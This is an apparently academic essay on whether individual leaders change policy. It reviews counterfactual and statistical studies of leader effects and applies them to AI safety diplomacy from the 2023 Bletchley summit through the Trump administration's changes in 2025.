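The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a good case for guessing what a different president would have done. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the threat was so urgent that almost any president would have gone after al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. But Iraq had not carried out the attacks, and George W. Bush could have relied on inspections and sanctions to contain it. Someone else could also easily have been president, since Bush won Florida, and with it the election, by only 537 votes.

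The usual explanation for the 2003 Iraq War is that Bush and his neoconservative advisers wanted to use American power to replace hostile dictatorships. Harvey (2012), in *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War*, calls this explanation almost universally accepted. He had never found it complete, and in Dalhousie University's *Gore of War?* (2009) he said he would test it by asking what a Gore administration would have done in Bush's place. *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a review of his 2011 book *Explaining the Iraq War*, quotes the logic of the test, which is that if the neoconservatives' preferences were necessary for the war, a Gore presidency would have been enough for peace. If Gore would also have gone to war, then the usual explanation is wrong.

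Al Gore might also have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election. He was one of only ten Democratic senators who voted for the Gulf War in 1991. He was vice president in 1998, when Clinton signed a law that made Saddam Hussein's removal American policy, and when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. As president, he would have read much the same mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as Bush. In October 2002, 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted to authorise a war.

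Harvey argues that Gore could have ended up at war without setting out to fight one. Gore would have gone to the United Nations and demanded that weapons inspectors return. Saddam let them back in only under threat of invasion, so Gore would have needed to make the same threat and send troops to back it up. When Saddam cooperated only in part, Gore would have had to choose between invading and backing down publicly.

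Harvey (2012), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, recalls that the political theorist Richard Ned Lebow scoffed at his book's argument until he read it. A later commenter on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, credited Harvey with demolishing the neoconservative thesis by showing how widespread opposition to Saddam was. Bruce Gilley, reviewing the book, complained that those who blame Bush had never shown that changing one variable would make all the others irrelevant.

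Elizabeth Saunders was not persuaded. In a post on Duck of Minerva, she describes Harvey's case as resting on structural factors that would have been the same under Gore. She doubts that Gore would have invaded, because Democrats who went along after Bush had put Iraq on the agenda might never have put it there themselves. Gore's speech of September 2002 supports her. He warned that a war with Iraq would distract the country from al-Qaeda, though he also accepted that Saddam was a threat. Saunders adds that there was more than one way to avoid the war. A president who thought invading Iraq meant rebuilding it might have decided the job was too difficult, while one who expected a quick operation might have gone in.

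Refuting the usual account requires only one believable route to war under Gore. Showing that he would probably have gone to war is harder, because every step on the route must be likely. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the September 11 attacks would still have happened, a 50% chance that Gore would then have made Iraq a priority, an 80% chance that he would have threatened invasion, and a 50% chance that he would have carried out the threat. Every step is at least as likely as not, but the chance of war by this route is only 18%. Someone who instead thinks Gore was 90% likely to make Iraq a priority and 80% likely to carry out his threat would get 52%.

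The comparison also needs a figure for the chance, as of January 2001, that Bush would invade. It should be below 100% even though he did invade, because nobody could have been sure then that he would. If the chance was 60%, having Bush rather than Gore raised the chance of war by 42 percentage points on the first set of guesses and by 8 on the second. Harvey has probably shown that the war did not depend on the neoconservatives alone. But most of the evidence about Democrats in 2002 comes from their reactions to a president who had already put Iraq on the agenda, so it does not show that the choice of president made little difference.

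### Leaders who died in office

Two careful scholars can therefore read the same documents and disagree by a factor of five about how much Bush mattered. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying many leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is close to random because it doesn't depend on recessions or shifts in public opinion.

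They listed the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 77 deaths of this kind. They did not count assassinations, because a country's troubles may lead people to kill its leader. They then dropped 15 deaths for lack of economic data and five that came too soon after the death of a previous leader, which left 57. Their main outcome was economic growth, which is a demanding test because a leader could change a great deal of policy without changing the growth rate.

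For each death, they compared average yearly growth in the five years before it with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth always varies, so they then had to work out how large a change to expect from luck. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of T years each has a variance of 2σ²/T from luck alone. Their statistic is

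J = the average of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T).

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. The changes in growth need to be squared because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so the average change across all 57 was almost exactly zero.

They found a J of 1.31. In a country where σ is 6 percentage points, luck alone would typically move the five-year average by 3.8 points, and the deaths raised this to about 4.3. The difference is small, but it implies that leaders differ a lot. If successive leaders are no more alike than any other two, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

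σ√((J − 1)/T) = 6 × √(0.31/5) ≈ 1.5

percentage points of growth a year. A country that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16% richer.

Luck would produce a J this high about 6% of the time, so the evidence is not overwhelming. Jones and Olken therefore added a test that does not depend on assumptions about how growth varies. They ranked the change at each leader's death among the changes at other dates in the same country. If leaders made no difference, the deaths would be spread evenly through the rankings, but too many were near the top or the bottom. Luck would produce a pattern this strong about 2% of the time. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

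The effect came from autocracies, where J was 1.62 across 29 deaths, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points of growth. Across the 22 deaths in democracies, J was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among the autocracies, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine without political parties and none in the 15 with them.

These results fit the domestic-institutions view well, and may mean that democratic leaders cannot do much to the economy. But the filtering Mukunda described may instead make democratic leaders so alike that the test cannot detect differences between them, a possibility that Jones and Olken acknowledge.

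Using leaders' deaths as natural experiments also has a problem, which is that successors are not chosen at random. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. The date of his death may have been random, but Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978 through a struggle within the party. If Deng won because many officials already wanted different economic policies, some of the credit for the faster growth belongs to them. The problem is smaller when a vice president from the same party takes over immediately, since the supporting coalition hardly changes.

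Jones and Olken's most relevant finding for international relations is that civil and foreign wars showed no unusual change after leaders died. They warn that wars are rare and that their sample may be too small to reveal an effect. The 57 deaths provide 285 country-years of evidence about the successors. If the yearly chance of a new war were 2%, we would expect about six wars, and a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

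### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken returned to war and institutions with a larger sample. *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares successful and failed attempts to assassinate the world's leaders between 1875 and 2004. Of the 298 attempts they found, 59 killed the leader. Countries where people try to kill the leader are not typical, so comparing them with peaceful ones would be misleading. But once someone has tried, chance often decides whether the leader lives. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, and a bomb exploded there 13 minutes later.

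An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful assassination attempt than after a failed one. The study found no comparable shift after the assassination of democratic leaders. The main effect on war was that small-scale conflicts tended to intensify when the leader died. There was weaker evidence that assassinations ended major wars sooner.

The 13-point gap includes more than the effect of losing an autocrat. Some of it may come from how rulers respond to failed attempts, since one who survives a bomb may arrest opponents and close newspapers. An assassination can also cause panic or revenge that an ordinary succession would not. These results are therefore better evidence that autocrats hold some political systems in place than of what happens when a leader retires or loses an election.

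### How much is luck?

Economic growth may change when leaders die, but this does not show which leaders were good for it. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's effect separately. They studied 650 leaders who had governed for at least three years, and could distinguish the effect from zero for only about 45.

Giving a leader full credit for growth during their term is the most natural way to judge them, but it is typically less accurate than assuming that all leaders are identical, because growth is very noisy. In the simulations, leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, lasting differences between countries have one of 1 point, and luck has one of 5 points a year. Over a four-year term, the standard deviation of average luck falls to 2.5 points. Giving the leader full credit therefore produces a typical error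 of √(1² + 2.5²), or about 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for assuming that all leaders are identical.

A better estimate gives the leader only part of the credit. With these figures, and no other information about the country, the right share is

1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 1² + 2.5²) = 0.24.

If a country grew 4 percentage points faster than its region over those four years, the best guess is that its leader contributed about 1 point. The full method, which also uses growth under the country's other leaders, reduces the leader's growth record to about a sixth of its size.

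Easterly and Pennings found more variation among autocrats than among democratic leaders, as Jones and Olken had. But growth is more erratic in autocracies, so individual autocrats were no more likely to stand out than individual democratic leaders. The clearest harmful effect was that of Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president. Much of the damage came from the sanctions that other countries imposed in response. An accurate estimate of a leader's effect can therefore include the effects of other governments' decisions, and this is likely to be common in diplomacy.

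In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) found a way to study every leader rather than only those who died. They calculate average growth under each leader and measure how much of the variation in growth these averages explain. Then they shuffle the order of leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term the same, and measure again. The shuffled leaders are in the wrong years, so most of what they appear to explain is luck or long-term trends. If the real order explains much more of the variation than the shuffled ones, leaders probably matter.

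For example, suppose a country's growth over three years was 2%, 2% and 5%, and that leader A governed for the first two years and leader B for the third. In the real order, the leaders account for all of the variation in growth. Assigning B to the first year and A to the last two raises A's average to 3.5%, and the leaders then account for only 25% of the variation. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence that the leaders differ. There are only two possible orders, so the real one would have a 50% chance of fitting best even if the leaders made no difference. The method therefore needs many leaders or many countries.

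Without such a check, leaders' apparent effects can be very large. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors of large American cities so that most were in the wrong years, the mayors still accounted for 61% of the variation in employment growth, the same share as in the real order. For national leaders, the real order accounted for 27.5% of the variation in economic growth, compared with an average of 24.4% for the shuffled orders, and only three of 1,000 shuffles did as well. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found with a different method.

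The paper describes this as about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, a figure that compares standard deviations (1.5 is a quarter of 6). "Variation explained" more often refers to variance, and on that measure leaders would account for about 6% (1.5² ÷ 6² ≈ 0.06). Both figures describe the same effect, which is large enough to matter to a country's people but too small to see in most individual cases.

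Berry and Fowler also found little evidence of leader effects in countries that had always been democracies, and they too suggest that the way democracies select leaders may be the reason.

Shuffling does not make the handovers random. If voters dismiss leaders after bad years, terms in office will line up with good and bad periods even if leaders do nothing. For growth, this is a minor problem. About 19% of leaders leave office in a given year, and unusually good growth lowers this by only 2.4 percentage points. In simulations with that much bias, the method detected nonexistent leader effects 5.5% of the time, close to the 5% expected without bias. The problem could be worse for foreign policy, since a lost war can remove a leader and change the country's policy at the same time.

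Berry and Fowler's results for American governors may be the most useful for understanding diplomacy. They found that governors affected state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but found little sign of effects on incomes or employment. A governor can propose a tax but has only limited influence over the economy. For a head of government, deciding whether to sign a declaration on AI is more like proposing a tax, so leaders could well have larger effects on diplomacy than on growth, even in democracies.

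### A test for AI diplomacy

AI safety diplomacy is too recent for any of these methods. The shuffling test, for example, does not work on the United States alone. Yearly data from 2023 to 2026 contain only two leaders, Joe Biden for two years and then Donald Trump for two. Berry and Fowler point out that the test fails when two leaders have terms of equal length, because swapping them produces the same fit.

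A researcher can still make a cruder comparison by recording, for each country, whether the leader changed and whether the government's policy on AI safety diplomacy changed. The three views differ on how often each combination should occur.

| | Policy changed | Policy stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leader changed | Structural view: rare, unless the country's position or the technology changed too. Domestic-institutions view: common if the supporting coalition changed, otherwise rare. Leader view: common if the two leaders held different beliefs. | Structural view: common. Domestic-institutions view: common if the coalition stayed the same. Leader view: rare, unless the two leaders agreed. |
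| Leader stayed | Structural view: common after a large change in the technology or in a rival's conduct. Domestic-institutions view: common if the coalition changed or wanted something new. Leader view: rare, unless the leader learned something or changed advisers. | Structural view: common while the country's position is stable. Domestic-institutions view: common while the coalition is stable. Leader view: common. |

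All three views allow for exceptions, so a defender of any of them could explain almost any case afterwards. An explanation counts as evidence only if it rests on something that was visible before the policy changed. A structural theorist should be able to show that an outside shock also changed policy in other states in a similar position. A defender of the domestic-institutions view should be able to name the groups whose demands changed. The best evidence for the leader view would be beliefs the new leader expressed before taking office, as in Saunders's work on Kennedy and Johnson.

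The cases where the leader stayed are needed to make sense of those where the leader changed. Suppose leader b replaces leader a while circumstances move from c to d. The total change in the country's conduct is

Y(b, d) − Y(a, c) = [Y(b, d) − Y(a, d)] + [Y(a, d) − Y(a, c)].

The left bracket is the leader effect plus the effect of any change in the coalition. The right bracket is what the old leader would have done differently as circumstances changed. Nobody can observe this, but countries that kept their leaders provide a rough estimate. If support for AI safety diplomacy fell by 5 points on a ten-point scale in countries with new leaders and by 2 points in countries that kept theirs, the estimated effect of the new leaders and their coalitions is 3 points.

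This works only if circumstances would have moved both groups of countries by the same amount, which is doubtful. A breakthrough by an American company gives the American government a lead to protect and the French government a reason to catch up. Countries also influence one another. If a new American president abandons an agreement and a British prime minister who was already in office follows, the comparison attributes the British change to circumstances and so understates the effect of the American election.

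Elections aren't random either. Few voters chose a national leader because of AI in these years, so demand for a particular AI policy did not usually decide who won. But voters did choose between candidates on regulation, China and international organisations, and a shift in public opinion on any of these could have pushed the losing candidate in the same direction as the winner. Studying handovers between leaders of the same party avoids part of this problem but understates how much leaders can differ.

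It can be hard to tell whether a policy changed. A government may rename its AI safety institute but keep its staff on the same work, or keep the name and cut the budget. Researchers who know which countries had new leaders may be quicker to see a policy change there, so they should write down what would count as a change before they look at the cases.

The greatest weakness is the small number of cases. Suppose that six of ten countries with new leaders changed their policy, and three of ten countries without them did. If we shuffled the labels "new leader" and "same leader" at random among the 20 countries, the "new leader" group would have at least that large a lead about 18% of the time. Even if every new leader changed policy and no continuing leader did, it would take at least six countries, three of each kind, to bring that chance down to 5%. This calculation also treats the countries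 as independent, which they are not.

With so few cases, the timing of policy reversals may be more informative than their number. When a government reverses its policy within days of a handover, the technology and the country's rivals have had little time to change, so the comparison is close to the one between Empress Elizabeth and Peter III in 1762. A reversal a year later has many more possible causes, and a reversal that officials began drafting under the previous leader is probably not the new leader's doing.

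## The rise of AI safety diplomacy, 2023 to 2024

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Xi Jinping and the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, were already in office then. Within a year, all their governments had endorsed a statement on the dangers of advanced AI. No change of leader can explain the start of this diplomacy, so evidence on whether individual leaders mattered has to come from how different leaders responded to the same news.

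| Date | Event | Who took part | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 May 2023 | G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima process | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU | Talks on generative AI, which led on 30 October to guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive order 14110 | President Biden | Developers of the most powerful models must tell the US government about them and share safety test results |
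| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, and a narrower agreement on testing |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside meeting, California | Biden and Xi | A promise of government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | American and Chinese officials | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
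| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 and the EU a ministerial statement | Cooperation between safety institutes, and promises by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima meeting | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 20–21 November 2024 | First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Shared research and joint testing of models |

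Only Biden's order had legal force, and Donald Trump repealed it in January 2025.

### The same news reached every government

AI developers added to the alarm. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Britain announced its summit a week later, City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* reported the news alongside the developers' warnings, and Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI* described governments around the world scrambling to get ahead of the technology.

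Several governments had acted on AI before that announcement. China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced models on 24 April. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House on 4 May, and the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process two weeks later under Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida. On 2 June Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on nuclear arms. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that the White House would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise the use of nuclear weapons without human involvement.

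Xi, Biden, Kishida and Britain's Rishi Sunak had little in common politically and relied on very different supporters, yet all their governments took up the subject within about two months. This is what the structural view predicts after a large change in technology, and it is strong evidence that some kind of AI diplomacy would have begun whoever was in office.

The cluster of events that autumn is weaker evidence that Britain's summit invitation was unimportant, though it looks even more impressive. Biden signed his order and the G7 published its code of conduct on the same day, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Both had known the summit's date for weeks and may have hurried to have something to show there. If so, the invitation partly caused the coincidence in timing.

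### How Sunak came to call a summit

Sunak described the decision in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 interview with Microsoft president Brad Smith on the podcast *Tools and Weapons*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told him in Downing Street that their systems were improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders would have to deal with the risks during their time in office. Sunak thought about it overnight, then told his staff that world leaders needed a separate forum on AI. Some officials doubted that Britain could arrange a summit on a new subject in six months.

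The dates fit this account. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) puts the meeting on 24 May, and Sunak announced the summit two weeks later, just before he saw Biden in Washington. The three visitors may well have prompted the summit, but they did not introduce Sunak to the subject. Britain's taskforce was already a month old, and the joint statement issued after the meeting, which EM360Tech quotes, called AI safety an international endeavour "as agreed at the G7", whose leaders had met days before. Sunak also now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, which gives him some reason to remember the industry's warning, and his own response to it, favourably.

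Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of the two representatives Sunak appointed to prepare the summit. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview he gave a few months later, he attributes much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that time to act was limited and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. Clifford had explained the hurry to members of Parliament six days after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

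Journalists reported more worldly motives. Readly's *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?* (2023) calls the summit Sunak's "brainchild" and says he wanted to make Britain a major player in AI and secure a political legacy. Morningstar's *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK* presents the plan as part of his effort to raise Britain's standing after Brexit. He was probably not seeking votes, since Matthew Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice.

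These motives are compatible, but they imply different things about Sunak's importance. Any British prime minister in 2023 would have wanted a role for the country after Brexit, and most would have liked a legacy. Far fewer heads of government believed that the important models were about a year away. Altman toured the world's capitals that spring, meeting Kishida in April and France's Emmanuel Macron in the same week as Sunak. He presumably told them much the same thing, but only Sunak responded by calling a summit. The comparison is imperfect, since Kishida already had the G7 to work through and France had no company as advanced as Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

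### The invitation to China

Sunak says leaving China out would have been the easiest choice. Relations had worsened over the telecoms company Huawei and the pandemic, and many members of his Conservative Party opposed the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider. He went ahead because China was the other country developing the technology and, in his view, would have the same reasons to worry about it.

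He did not decide alone. By his own account, he discussed the question with Biden, Sullivan and Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, because he wanted to stay aligned with Washington. Clifford says the invitation was the British government's early position, because international talks without China would not be credible. He also found Beijing much keener than he had expected, and compared the task to "pushing on an open door". Chinese experts used the same categories of risk as Western experts.

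The summit's design made the invitation easier to defend. China took part fully on the first day and signed the declaration. On the second day it joined a meeting of ministers, who agreed to commission a scientific report on AI. Sunak chaired a separate session on safety testing without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU at that session, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Clifford told MPs that Britain had planned this division from the start. Western companies did not serve customers in China, and Britain would not discuss intrusive security tests with a government it did not cooperate with on security.

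The invitation is good evidence for the leader view because some of the people whose support Sunak needed opposed it, so he was not simply doing what his coalition wanted. An invitation also needs no vote, unlike a treaty, so his opponents could not easily stop him.

### An institute to test models

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech a week before the summit. The institute grew out of the taskforce. According to TIME, Clifford had helped design the taskforce in the spring on the model of Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce. Three leading companies had agreed in June to let it test their models.

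Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, gave MPs three reasons for having the institute: companies were rushing to market, they should not be "marking their own homework" (a phrase he took from Sunak), and the science of testing was so new that public money would do a lot of good. Clifford added that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and that competition would make such delays expensive. Private companies also lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed for some tests. The government gave the institute £100 million for that financial year and the next, and promised to continue funding it at that level until the end of the decade.

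TIME says that the United States, Singapore and Japan have since emulated the institute, though the American case is less clear. In London on 1 November, the day the summit opened, Harris announced a US institute, so American officials must have planned it beforehand. They could have copied the British taskforce, but Biden's order had also just given the government a great deal of testing work that some agency would have to do.

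Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed there to connect their institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the network's mission as speeding up the science of AI safety through shared resources and joint evaluations, many of which the British institute has led or helped to lead.

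### Would another prime minister have done the same?

Greenstein's first test is whether the outcome depended on the action, and his second is whether the action depended on the particular person who took it. How well Sunak does on these tests depends on which outcome we consider.

Governments would have negotiated about AI without the Bletchley summit. The G7 was already doing so, and British officials presented the summit as an addition to such talks, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Clifford told MPs that the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 had also discussed AI. He credited the summit only with putting *safety* at the heart of the agenda, and said that in the summer he would probably have settled for that as the main result. His claim seems fair. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious,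 even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or loss of control. Some group of governments would probably have issued such a warning before long, but it is less certain that the group would have included both the United States and China.

The effect on timing is easier to establish. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the UN, so the two countries would have put their names to a common text within five months of Bletchley anyway. The resolution was mainly about using AI for development and contained little about catastrophe. Clifford thought this short gap mattered because China felt far behind in AI in late 2023 and therefore wanted to talk, but its confidence was returning within months. He doubted that even the Bletchley text would have been possible in May 2024.

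Later events gave his guess some support. China sent representatives to Seoul that May but did not sign the ministerial statement. The same ten countries and the EU that had attended Sunak's testing session without China issued the leaders' declaration there. But Chinese officials had met American ones in Geneva a week earlier, so China was still interested in talking. It may have objected to the Seoul text, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

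Of Sunak's effects, those on the venue and the guest list are the best supported. The second test requires plausible substitutes, and recent British politics offers several. Truss had beaten Sunak for the party leadership in September 2022 and might have survived with a less disastrous budget. Her letter is unusually direct evidence of what she would have done about China, though former leaders can take positions that they might soften in office. Boris Johnson considered standing again that October. He had warned the UN about AI in 2019, so he might have liked the idea of a summit. Any substitute would have had Google DeepMind, the intelligence agencies and the same need to find Britain a role after Brexit. But these did not make Britain the obvious host. Verdict reports that Sunak had to answer questions about why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" country. In the Blavatnik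 School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin wrote that the British state's reputation had suffered so badly that almost any announcement from its ministers met with cynicism.

As a rough guess, suppose another prime minister had a 40% chance of calling a global AI summit in 2023 and, having called one, a 50% chance of inviting China. The chance of a summit with China in Britain that year would then have been 20%. Giving more weight to Britain's advantages by doubling the first figure would raise the result to only 40%. The doubts inside Whitehall also support a low estimate, because they suggest that officials would not have proposed such a summit themselves. However, the main source for those doubts is Sunak, and there is evidence that others deserve credit too. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, attributes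 the breakthrough to British officials, and Sunak himself praises the team that visited governments and companies around the world. He also needed Biden, who supported the plan and sent Harris.

Sunak got weaker terms than he had hoped for. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he wanted a global regulator based in Britain and an international research centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Neither came about. The declaration created no formal obligations, and Clifford told MPs that companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement "tomorrow". The domestic-institutions view explains this better than the leader view. The companies had the models and no government was ready to compel access to them before release, so the agreement contained what the companies would accept. Sunak himself disliked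 heavy regulation, however, so it is hard to say how much of the result was his doing. His clearest personal influence on the terms is the idea that a public body should test models before their release. He was still defending it in 2026, when he said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that judging the companies' work was a job for democratic institutions.

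Sunak mattered less to how long the arrangements lasted. He lost office in July 2024, just over eight months after announcing the institute, but it had staff, a budget and agreements with companies, and the new Labour government kept it. The summits had no such protection. Clifford counted the promise of two more, in South Korea and France, among Bletchley's main achievements, but when an MP asked whether they would also focus on safety, he said the hosts would decide.

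### From Woodside to one sentence in Lima

Sunak had little to do with the U.S.-China talks on AI, which Biden and Xi agreed to hold two weeks after his summit. At Woodside, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks" (The American Presidency Project, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2023). Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirmed the agreement. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it modest because neither side had said what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

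The talks took place in Geneva six months later. The American Presidency Project's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say the meeting focused on military uses. This is doubtful, because the American statement lists officials from foreign, commercial, scientific and internet agencies but none from either country's defence ministry. MacCarthy and Schonander also point out that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, which helped to prepare for Geneva. Those talks started while Trump was president, so interest in such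 talks predated Biden's presidency.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ..." in Lima. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Hardly anyone wanted to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but China distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording elsewhere, so by agreeing China would visibly separate its position from Russia's.

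A structural theorist can explain most of this. Two rivals found a promise that required neither to give up any weapons, and they still needed a year because each wondered what the other would gain. The timing is harder to explain structurally. In September 2024 China had declined to endorse a text on military AI at a separate conference in Seoul, and a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed. According to The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. The balance of power had not shifted in two months, and a difference between leaders can't explain the change either, because the same two men were in office on both dates. China may simply have found it easier to make the promise to the United States alone than in a text written by dozens of governments.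 Trump had also won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting, and both governments knew the meeting was their last chance to finish anything while Biden was in office.

The best evidence of a personal role concerns Xi. Radio Free Asia's *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* reports that before Woodside, a senior White House official told reporters Xi had gathered so much power that lower-level diplomacy with China was often not fruitful. That would explain why the agreements came at meetings between the two presidents, while the officials in Geneva produced nothing significant. It shows that a deal needed Xi's consent. China had no other leader in these years, so we can't know whether another would have refused the deal or agreed to it sooner. The United States was about to change presidents, and when a reporter in Lima asked whether Trump would carry out the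 agreement on AI, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

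## What happened when leaders changed, 2024 to early 2026

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and repealed Biden's AI order the same day. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, spoke at the next AI summit, in Paris, and the United States refused to sign the statement that most of the other governments endorsed. The change of president does not explain everything that happened in Paris. Britain, which still had Sunak's institute, also refused to sign, and Emmanuel Macron, France's president since 2017, had begun to turn the summit away from safety before the American election was decided.

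### What had changed before January 2025

Trump can hardly have caused a decline that began before the American election of 5 November 2024. Changes between the election and his inauguration are harder to classify, because governments had time to adapt to him.

| Date | Change | Leader in office |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy try to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act | Macron, Scholz, Meloni |
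| May 2024 | France is already calling its summit the "AI Action Summit" | Macron |
| July 2024 | Britain's new government orders a plan to raise growth through AI | Starmer |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission argues that regulation is holding back European technology companies | von der Leyen |
| September 2024 | California's governor, a Democrat, vetoes a bill requiring safety plans from developers of the largest models | Newsom |
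| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its growth plan | Starmer |

So politicians of several parties had begun to worry more about falling behind in AI and less about its dangers. But none of these governments had stopped its safety work, and some of that work was still growing. The network of safety institutes first met in November 2024, and South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law that December. Governments had mainly changed their emphasis before Trump returned to office, and the withdrawals came afterward.

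### From Biden to Trump

The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a notice to Congress, confirms that Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through a general order cancelling many of Biden's policies. Developers no longer had to report to the government under the order, but the repeal did not close the American AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had founded and could keep.

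In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described the speech as a rebuke to Europe. Vance was less absolute than the headlines suggested. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, notes approvingly that he said not all concerns about safety should "go out the window". He also asked for international rules that would encourage AI development.

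The American refusal to sign is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in one paragraph, but most of the text is about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. They also endorsed a UN dialogue on AI governance and mentioned gender equality. A Republican administration had many reasons to dislike the statement, and would probably have refused to sign it even without the paragraph on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted governments to do more about the risks, called the summit a missed opportunity.

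In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept much of the institute's old job, including signing voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also gained work that Biden's officials had not emphasised, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in rivals' systems and opposing foreign regulation that the Trump administration considered burdensome.

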